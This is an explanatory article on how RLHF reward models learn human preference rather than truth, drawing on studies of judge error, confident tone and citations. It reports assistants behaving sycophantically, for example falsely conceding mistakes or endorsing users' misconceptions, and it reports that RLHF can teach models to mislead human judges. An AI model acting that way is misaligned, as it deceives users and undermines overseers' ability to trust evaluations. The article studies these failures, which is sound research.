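# Reward models that learn human preference rather than truth, and why inspection misses the difference

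## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To build one, developers ask people to read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, then adjust the program until its scores reproduce those picks. The developers then use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

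Reward models learn from human comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. In its first round of training, a language model only learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This teaches it to continue text plausibly, but not to reliably answer a question, admit doubt or refuse a dangerous request. People can recognise such behaviour more easily than they can specify it. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that raters can often pick the better of two answers even when they could not write the ideal one themselves.

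People prefer one answer to another for many reasons, and truth is only one of them. They usually pick the true answer when they can tell which one it is, but they still pick one when they can't, and the reward model learns from those choices too.

### From two answers to a trained model

Researchers first used human comparisons in this way to train simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later models that summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their version is still the easiest to learn from.

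The team hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to imitate those answers. The result is the base model, meaning the language model before any training against a reward. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the team then sampled between four and nine answers and had a contractor, called the judge, rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

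To turn the rankings into scores, the team took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, which outputs words, and had the model output a single number instead. They fitted that number with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 2.5 and answer B scores 1.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

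Training fits the reward model by minimizing a total penalty. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's actual pick. If the judge picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.31. If the judge picks B, it is 1.31, and training shifts the parameters to narrow A's lead. If 100 judges compare the same pair and 73 pick A, the total penalty is smallest when A leads by almost exactly 1, because the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27. The score difference therefore reflects how often people pick one answer over the other.

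The model's predictions depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, as Zhao proves and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical perspective, also stresses. The zero point is a convention, which Ouyang and colleagues set at the average score of the answers their contractors had written. A high score therefore predicts that judges would pick the answer over others to the same prompt, but it does not establish that the answer is good in itself.

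A high score also doesn't show that an answer is true. The penalty depends only on the data, which consist of prompts, pairs of answers and the judges' picks. If 73 of the 100 judges pick a false answer over a true one, the best fit scores the false answer 1 higher, which is a perfect result by the fitting objective. Truth affects the scores only through the picks, and many other things affect the picks too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity among the things a judge weighs, all of which collapse into one bit of data recording which answer the judge picked.

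A developer can use these scores in two ways. The first, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, which is a stronger push towards high reward.

The other way is to change the language model itself, by training it to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the base model

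The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the trained model favours answers that the base model would seldom have written. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the base model in pursuit of reward. According to Zhao, the penalty keeps answers similar to those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and it stops the language model from collapsing onto a few odd answers that happen to score well. The penalty does not distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones, and optimisation against the scores can enlarge a small bias in them.

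Judges preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries. Its rate of invented content was 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. So a reward based on human preference can also do a good deal to favour truthful answers. But in these tasks the judge can check the answer against the source text, which is about the most favourable case.

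### Correctness, the judge's verdict and the learned score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities: correctness, the judge's verdict and the learned score. An answer is correct if it is true or does what was requested, as determined by a better check than the judge's own. The reward model produces the learned score without any person present.

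One experiment separates a reward model's score, a human judge's verdict and the correct answer. One of its tasks asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer to each question was correct, while the experiment's judges had three minutes. During training, the score came from a reward model fitted to human evaluations collected earlier. Developers hope that the score matches the verdict and that the verdict matches correctness, but they have no direct way to connect the score to correctness.

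For a programming task, the same researchers lacked the data to fit a reward model, so they imitated one with a rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They had noticed that judges mostly tried a couple of simple tests. The rule's results correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Correctness, meaning that a program passed the full set of tests, correlated with the judges' verdicts at only 0.49.

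Errors can come from the judges or from the reward model. A judge error occurs when a judge prefers the less correct answer. An imitation error occurs when the reward model ranks two answers differently from the judges it was meant to imitate. Suppose two answers address which planet is nearest to the Earth, averaged over time. One correctly says Mercury and explains that Venus comes closer at its nearest approach but spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun. The other says Venus in a confident sentence.

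- The judge picks Venus, and the reward model scores Venus higher. This is a judge error and no imitation error: the reward model has copied a mistake faithfully.
- The judge knows some astronomy and picks Mercury, but the reward model scores Venus higher, perhaps because short confident answers won many of the comparisons it was fitted to. This is an imitation error and no judge error.
- The judge picks Venus, and the reward model scores Mercury higher. Both errors are present, and they cancel.

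Someone who compared the reward model with the judge would count the third case as a failure and the first as a success.

The InstructGPT figures give some idea of how common imitation error is. The reward models predicted the picks of the judges whose comparisons had trained them 72.4% of the time, and the picks of judges whose comparisons were not used in training 69.6% of the time. The training judges agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. When people split on a pair, no single ranking can match them all, so many of the models' wrong predictions come from disagreement among people, which better fitting could not remove. None of these percentages measures judge error, because counting judge errors requires the correct answers, which the comparisons do not contain.

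### Questions of taste and questions of fact

So far "verdict" has meant both preference, which is picking one of two answers for any reason, and approval, which is judging an answer to be good or correct. A judge may prefer the better written of two answers but approve of neither, believing both to be wrong. Wen and colleagues asked for approval by having judges state how confident they were that the answer was right. One of their reward models was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see the output of two language models and say which is better.

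What a preference means depends on the instructions the judges were given. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told their judges to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told judges to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". By then the reward model had already learned from choices made under the earlier instructions.

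For some requests, preference is the right target. If a user wants a birthday poem and readers like one poem better than another, there is no further fact for them to get wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on what judges' opinions are for, puts the choice between an excited and a neutral tone in this category. Whether a statement about the dose of a medicine is correct belongs to a different category, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The judge's pick is evidence about that answer, and it can mislead. The paper also describes a middle category, with offensiveness as the example, where the standard is what a community believes, so the right way to measure it is to poll that community.

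Most real requests involve both taste and fact. Suppose a woman writes that she has had a headache for three days, is frightened that it might be a tumour, and wants to know if it is all right that she has been taking ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Her preference largely settles the questions of taste, such as whether the reply should address her fear first, how long it should be and how formal it should sound. Whether ibuprofen interferes with her tablets is a question of fact (it can raise blood pressure and weaken several common blood pressure drugs), and so is which symptoms should send her to a doctor at once.

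Suppose a judge compares two replies to a medical question, a warm one that says a drug combination is harmless and a curt one that warns against it. If the judge picks the warm reply, the data record only that it won, not whether the judge liked the warmth, believed the reassurance or both. Zhao gives a similar medical example in which the more cautious answer beats one that omits an important caveat, and points out that even this sound pick leaves open how much the judge valued caution and how much brevity. The reward model has to infer the judge's reasons from many such pairs, and several sets of reasons may fit them equally well.

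Coyne proposes splitting the judging into separate dimensions and choosing judges for each. Judges of fact should have relevant knowledge, while judges of a community's standards should be representative of it. Pooling many opinions is cheaper, but by Condorcet's jury theorem it helps only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because a misleading answer fools most people, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding judges would push these figures closer to 100% and 0%.

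### Where human preference still enters

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the 2022 recipe became one component of a larger one. By 2024, openly published recipes often used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Zhao derives this method from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it still trains the model towards what judges pick. The same recipes added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. These checks became central to training in 2025, and in 2026 many developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. Rewards can also come from written rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes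 how a rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results combine into a score.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, an October 2026 report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a training stage that uses both automatic checks and learned rewards, with each sample sent to whichever scorer suits it. A solution to a competitive programming problem gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Conversation has no such test, so NVIDIA trains a specialist model for it, mainly by RLHF. An AI judge compares each of the model's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate rubrics.

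An AI judge of this kind, which NVIDIA calls a generative reward model, writes out its reasoning before it scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes one that works through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Human judgments still shape the scores through the judge's training data. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained that line of AI judges on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, along with a portion of the votes from Chatbot Arena and some synthetic safety data. The October 2026 recipe adds newly collected preference data.

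Rubrics can also come from human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criteria for each request, and tests those criteria by how well they reproduce people's choices between two reports. People can also contribute by writing answers. Training for the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, learned reward models and AI judges, and adds expert human answers as a reference for style, because models trained only on model-written text drift towards verbose and formulaic prose.

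*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training that partly resembles the separation Coyne recommends. A specialist in instruction-following and factuality earns reward for declining to answer when it is unsure, while a different specialist learns conversation from an AI judge. Even the factuality specialist gets some preference training, to keep its answers helpful and pleasant to read. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with automatic checks reserved for domains that allow them. The question from the woman with the headache has a factual answer but is conversational, and the reward for the reply may come from an AI judge that learned its standards from people's choices.

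## Where human judges follow the truth and where they depart from it

Human judges pick true answers over false ones more often than not, because they already know many answers and can easily check others, for example by adding up a column of figures or comparing a summary with its source article. When they neither know nor check, they rely on cues, the visible features that people use as signs of quality, such as whether an answer names a source or how sure it sounds. Many cues are somewhat informative, because people who know a subject tend to write about it differently from people who are guessing.

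### What a check costs and what a cue is worth

A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which the answer that shows more of the cue is also the more correct one. At 50% the cue carries no information, and below 50% it misleads. Suppose a judge can settle 40 of every 100 comparisons from knowledge or a quick check, always correctly, and decides the other 60 by a cue with a validity of 65%. The judge gets 40 + 39 = 79 right. All 21 mistakes fall among the pairs the judge couldn't settle, and each favours a false answer that shows more of the cue, whereas typing mistakes would not consistently favour one kind of answer.

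Whether a comparison falls among the 40 or the 60 depends largely on how much it costs to check the answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read claims from AI answers, inspected candidate evidence for each one and recorded the passage that decided it. This cost about $7.50 per claim, and for 29% of the claims the annotators still found too little evidence to decide. At that price, verifying an answer with ten factual claims costs $75.

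Judges who compare whole answers spend much less time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid their judges 30 pence to score a pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical judge spent less than a minute and a half reading a request and two answers and scoring both.

In that time a judge can easily miss one false statement in a long answer. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two long factual answers to each question, inserted errors into one by hand, and asked three non-expert judges which was better. The judges called 18% of the pairs ties, and on the rest they chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time. The researchers suggest that a judge who overlooks the error may go by the quality of the writing instead.

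### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking and colleagues set out to learn which faults an overall score picks up. They gathered 900 answers, some from four language models and some written by people, to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
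- acting outside the limits of a chatbot, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting something in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores afterwards, and in almost every case their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did. Looking for faults changed how people judged the answer as a whole, so only the scores from the group that didn't mark errors reflect ordinary preferences.

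The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the second group's scores from the first group's marks. Each weight is the average number of points an answer loses for having a given error. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual error and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types received no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, too few for the regression to show much about them.

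The low weight on factual errors may mean that people miss them, rather than that they don't mind them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the error markers agreed with each other at 0.94 about refusals, which anyone can see at a glance, but only 0.64 about factual errors, even though they were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Unreliable marks make a regression understate how much the underlying error matters, so some of the low weight may reflect poor detection by the markers as well as by the scorers.

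An attention check in the same study shows how judges' general impression of an answer can affect how they judge its facts. The researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different request. Judges correctly rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though the mismatch didn't make it less accurate and they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

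### Confident answers and complex ones

For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. They gave the language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative, or to use either simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 new answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer really contains, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the rates of factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

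| Instruction to the language model | Marked by the judges | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious, defensive and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative, assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The judges reported far too few errors under every instruction, and how far they fell short depended on tone. For cautious answers, they marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did. For authoritative answers, they marked them less than a tenth as often. The authoritative answers looked the most accurate of all to the judges, when in fact they contained about as many errors as the simple ones and twice as many as the cautious ones. (Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left fewer statements to get wrong.)

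The previous cue misled judges. Complex language, on these figures, was a useful sign of accuracy, but judges made little use of it. Answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors than those in simple language, 18.6% against 25.0%, so judges would have been right to trust them more. Yet judges marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in both, 4.4% for complex language and 5.1% for simple.

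However, the researchers' own figures rest on about 60 answers per instruction. Chance could produce the difference between simple and complex language, which is roughly four answers, or the difference between authoritative answers and those written without an instruction, which is about two. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers also acknowledge that they were neither blind nor disinterested when they checked the answers.

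Overall scores also tended to be higher for answers that sounded confident. A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, and these ratings correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68 and 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Judges may reward confidence, or good answers may simply read as more confident, and the correlations can't show which. The researchers also set the tone themselves through the instructions, and the answers they had made cautious received the worst scores, which is some evidence that judges reward confidence. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing lowered scores more than any other error, so refusals may explain part of the difference.

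Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a commercial Cohere model trained without it. At the same level of rated quality, Llama's answers sounded more assertive. The two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Answers that agree with the user

Another cue is whether the answer agrees with what the user already thinks. Unlike how confident an answer sounds, this depends on who asked the question. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of correctness or sound judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found it in all of them.

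The five assistants commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, but still on 42%. A user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis, though they could name the right poet if asked.

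All five assistants had gone through training on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the one inside a reward model:

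P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × feature)

Each feature counts as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. The formula correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of the pairs held out from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%.

Both figures are closer to the highest possible accuracy than they look. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on this dataset. If each judge independently picks the more popular answer of a pair with probability q, two judges agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 63% when q is about 0.76. A model that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match a single judge about 76% of the time, and no model could do better. So 23 features that can each be described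 in a sentence account for most of what is predictable in these judges' choices.

With everything else equal, having more of any one feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred. People's choices therefore push a reward model towards both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

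The finding that people reward truthfulness is somewhat doubtful, because GPT-4 rated which answer was more truthful and nobody checked the facts. If GPT-4 rated a false answer as more truthful and the human judge preferred it too, the analysis would count that as a person rewarding truth.

### Easy and hard misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to see what happens when truth and agreement conflict. About half came from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast that debunks health fads, and GPT-4 generated the others. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty according to the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes "Climate change is a hoax," and the hardest includes the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space (it is white).

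In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The reply is one of three kinds. A bare correction is a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right." An explained correction gives the reasons in a paragraph. A sycophantic reply argues persuasively that the user is right. To make the sycophantic reply as strong as possible, the researchers told a model to deceive subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

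The reward model used to train Claude 2 had itself been trained on human judgments of helpfulness. It ranked the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. But that comparison sets a polished paragraph against one dismissive sentence, and a reader who didn't know which was true might reasonably find the paragraph more helpful. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and the model usually ranked it above the sycophantic reply. It did so less often as the misconceptions got harder, and at the hardest level it ranked the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

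Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between the explained correction and the sycophantic reply. They showed the same trend. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose, because they found it harder to tell which reply was right. Vanity can't explain the result, since none of them was the user in the dialogue and they had no belief of their own to protect.

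Two features of the test make the slope steeper than it might be elsewhere. The researchers told the crowdworkers not to look anything up, because the study was testing how well people supervise answers outside their expertise. And every false reply was chosen from many candidates as the most persuasive, whereas ordinary wrong answers aren't selected to be persuasive.

Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the statements they treat as misconceptions may be true. Those statements would tend to be placed in the harder levels, because difficulty was based on how likely Claude 2 thought a statement was to be true. The hardest level includes the claim that "the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing", which is partly an opinion and partly correct. Some of the 45% may therefore come from bad test items.

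The last experiment measured how well the reward model selects truthful replies from a large sample. For each misconception, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies from the model instructed to deceive, a few of which corrected the user anyway. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model made the chosen replies more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of them were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer, which always selects a truthful reply if there is one, would have reduced that to about 25%, the cases where the sample contained no truthful reply. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful reply but the reward model scored a false one higher.

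### Asking the same reward model for the truth

Sharma and colleagues also ran the selection with an added exchange before the misconception, in which the user asks for a purely factual assessment, whatever the user may believe, and the assistant agrees to give one. The same reward model then made more truthful choices than before, but they were still much less truthful than the ideal scorer's.

A reward model scores a reply in the context of the preceding dialogue. If the user has asked for accuracy above all, a blunt correction is the reply most likely to satisfy them, so its score rises. But the reward model can raise the scores of the right replies only if it can already separate them from the wrong ones. The result therefore suggests that the model could partly distinguish true replies from false ones, but gave truth too little weight under ordinary conditions. If so, some of its errors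 come from what it learned to reward, and only the rest come from a lack of knowledge.

The preface could also have improved the results merely by raising the score of any disagreement, since every statement in this test was false. Including true statements would have distinguished the two explanations. A second set of tests in the same paper, with fewer samples, partly addresses this. There the preface also reduced sycophancy on trivia questions, including some where the user had suggested the right answer and disagreeing would have been a mistake. In most of them, though, the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one.

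In those tests, a reward model with this weakness didn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. Using the unprompted reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies made the assistant less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution of a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so human preference can't be the only source of it.

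Findeis and colleagues later found that instructions made a similar difference to an AI judge. When they asked GPT-4o only which of two long answers was better, it chose the one without planted errors 63% of the time. With a fuller prompt that, among other things, told it to write its own answer first, it did so 78% of the time. Part of the gain may come from writing that answer, which gives the judge something to compare the others with.

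### Judges with more time, expertise or help

The models in both 2023 studies are long out of date, and the judges in those studies worked fast or without reference material. Judges in newer studies have had better conditions and make fewer errors, but their errors are still concentrated where checking is hard.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to rate the accuracy of 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The crowdworkers could use the whole web and spent about two and a half minutes on each sentence, longer than Hosking's typical judge spent on a pair of complete answers. Individual judges were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after more practice, individuals reached 82.7%.

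The researchers also had an AI fact-checker, which reported its confidence and was right 87.7% of the time overall. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, even with search, compared with about 82% on the rest, as implied by the published figures. The fact-checker's own accuracy fell further on those 280 sentences, to 60.5%, so what is hard for an AI system is only a loose guide to what is hard for people. This is another reason to treat Sharma's difficulty levels as approximate.

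Expertise seems to change which cues judges reward. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from ordinary users on pairs of answers with web citations. For some 800 conversations, they used a language model to classify each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it, and estimated how each kind affected the vote. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users apparently rewarded the presence of citations and seldom opened them. In an otherwise even match, either weight raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

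Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site, *SciArena*, where researchers voted on answers to questions about scientific literature. Supporting citations counted in an answer's favor (a weight of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones counted against it (−0.154). The number of citations mattered much less to these voters than to ordinary users (0.039 against 0.209), and so did length. Expertise may not explain all of the difference, since SciArena also stripped out formatting and attracted narrower questions. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a cue which misleads one group of judges can inform another.

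Experts still disagree about what is correct. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered specialists $250 an hour to judge long answers, with three specialists per answer. At first, all three gave the same yes-or-no verdict on correctness only 61% of the time. Clearer instructions raised this to 75%. Three independent experts would agree at those rates if each were right about 85% and 91% of the time, respectively.

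Help from an AI system can improve judges' verdicts, but it can also pass on the system's mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on their 280 hard sentences. Showing judges only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI fact-checker's verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the verdict was correct, but made judges significantly less accurate than unaided judges where it was wrong. Once the judges had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that included the verdict and a confidence score lowered their overall accuracy.

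In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off on a larger scale, with 416 judges and 3,957 questions chosen because current models often get them wrong. Unaided committees of three were right 62.5% of the time overall, and 36.7% of the time on the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered wrongly. When the judges could see up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument, the second figure fell to 20.6%.

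The judges didn't know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, and the candidates appeared in random order. Yet on one set of questions, about whether a model was lying, judges who picked from the list did worse than chance when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was correct. They chose the correct candidate only 11% of the time, while picking at random among the three would have found it 33% of the time. Whatever led Sonnet to favour the wrong answer, or made the argument for it persuasive, also misled the judges.

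## Why a reward model can pass its tests and still misjudge truth

Developers usually test a reward model on human comparisons that they kept out of its training. They count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judge picked. This count reflects imitation error and ignores judge error, so a faithfully copied mistake counts as a success. The argument that a reward model can pass such a test while misjudging truth has four premises and a conclusion:

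1. The labels that train a reward model come from judges.
2. Judge errors gather where errors are hard to detect.
3. The reward model learns the judges' habits, including the habits behind their errors.
4. The tests take their labels from the same kind of judge.
5. Therefore measured agreement can stay high while correctness fails in the places where judges can't tell.

The conclusion is only about what can happen. How often it happens depends on how far the premises hold, and each premise faces a serious objection.

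### A thousand comparisons

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, judges choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. They can check 900 of the comparisons and are right on 95% of those, or 855. They can't check the other 100, so they rely on a cue that happens to mislead, such as a confident tone, and are right on only 40. In total they pick the correct answer 895 times.

Now test two reward models against the judges' labels. One copies every pick perfectly, and the other always scores the correct answer higher.

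| | Agreement with the judges | Correct on all 1,000 | Correct on the 100 uncheckable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 100% | 89.5% | 40% |
| Perfect truth-tracker | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who chooses by test score will keep the imitator and discard the truth-tracker. A larger test would not help, since 100,000 comparisons of the same kind would give the same percentages. The test also would not detect judges doing worse on the hard pairs. If they got all 100 wrong, the imitator would still score 100%, and its overall correctness would fall only from 89.5% to 85.5%.

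### Labels from other sources, and errors that cancel

One objection to the first premise is that not all training labels come from judges. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge on about 31,000 comparisons. Roughly half came from HelpSteer3, the human preference dataset that NVIDIA also uses, and the rest from collections on mathematics, code, safety and instruction-following. In mathematics and code, a label can be based on a known solution or a test instead of someone's opinion.

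Better labels of this kind improve the checkable part of the data. In the example, correct labels for all 900 checkable pairs would remove 45 judge errors. The other 60 would remain because they are in pairs that nobody has an independent way to check. The objection therefore holds only if what the model learns from the clean labels carries over to those pairs.

Another common defence of human labels, that mistakes average out, holds for slips but not for errors that follow a cue the model can learn. If a tired judge clicks the wrong button, nothing in the two answers predicts the error, so a model fitted to many comparisons will tend to score the correct answer higher on such pairs. Suppose all 45 errors on the checkable pairs are slips, while the picks on the uncheckable pairs follow a learnable cue. The model then agrees with the judges on 955 pairs and is correct on 940. Averaging makes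 it more accurate than the judges who trained it (94% against 89.5%), but it is still wrong on 60 of the 100 uncheckable pairs, and the truth-tracker still scores six points lower on the test.

Averaging can also make matters worse. Suppose that on every hard pair, 60% of judges would pick the false answer and 40% the true one. A model that learns the majority view will score the false answer higher on all 100 of these pairs. It agrees with the judges' picks on 855 + 60 = 915 pairs, or 91.5%, and is correct on 90%. The truth-tracker agrees on 89.5%. It is therefore ten points more correct but scores two points lower on the test, and on 1,000 comparisons a two-point gap is not much more than chance can produce.

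Whether averaging helps therefore depends on how much of the judges' behaviour is shared and predictable. Oprea and Bâra tested this indirectly on the public Anthropic dataset. They gave ten language models four extra facts about each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic its wording was, and how closely it resembled the request in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' prediction of human picks rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each fact had a weak effect alone, but combinations mattered more. Some predictable habits may well be right, such as favouring refusals of dangerous requests. But none of the four facts is about truth, so the results show that a model can learn a good deal about what people pick without learning which answer is true.

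### Two rules that fit the same labels

One objection is that a reward model may learn to favour true answers even though some of its labels are wrong. Judges are right far more often than wrong, so the rule "score the true answer higher" explains most of their choices. A model trained on a large part of the internet might learn that rule and apply it even where the judges were fooled.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this possibility through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. The system includes a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and choose the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

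Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the picture. The researchers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on answers that people gave in situations simple enough to understand.

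Two quite different rules would do well in this training:

- The truth-reporter finds whatever in the predictor represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. (The original name is "direct translator".)
- The judge-predictor takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. (The original name is "human simulator".)

The two rules give the same answer on every example that people judged correctly, so training doesn't favor either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the AI's choice between them to a coin flip. The rules give different answers only when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

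A similar choice arises when a reward model scores a reply saying that ibuprofen is harmless with blood pressure tablets. The model could lower the score because the statement is false, or raise it because a judge would believe the statement and find it reassuring. The comparison is inexact because the thought experiment assumes a predictor that already represents the truth, while a reward model may not represent the relevant pharmacology, in which case neither rule would let it detect the error.

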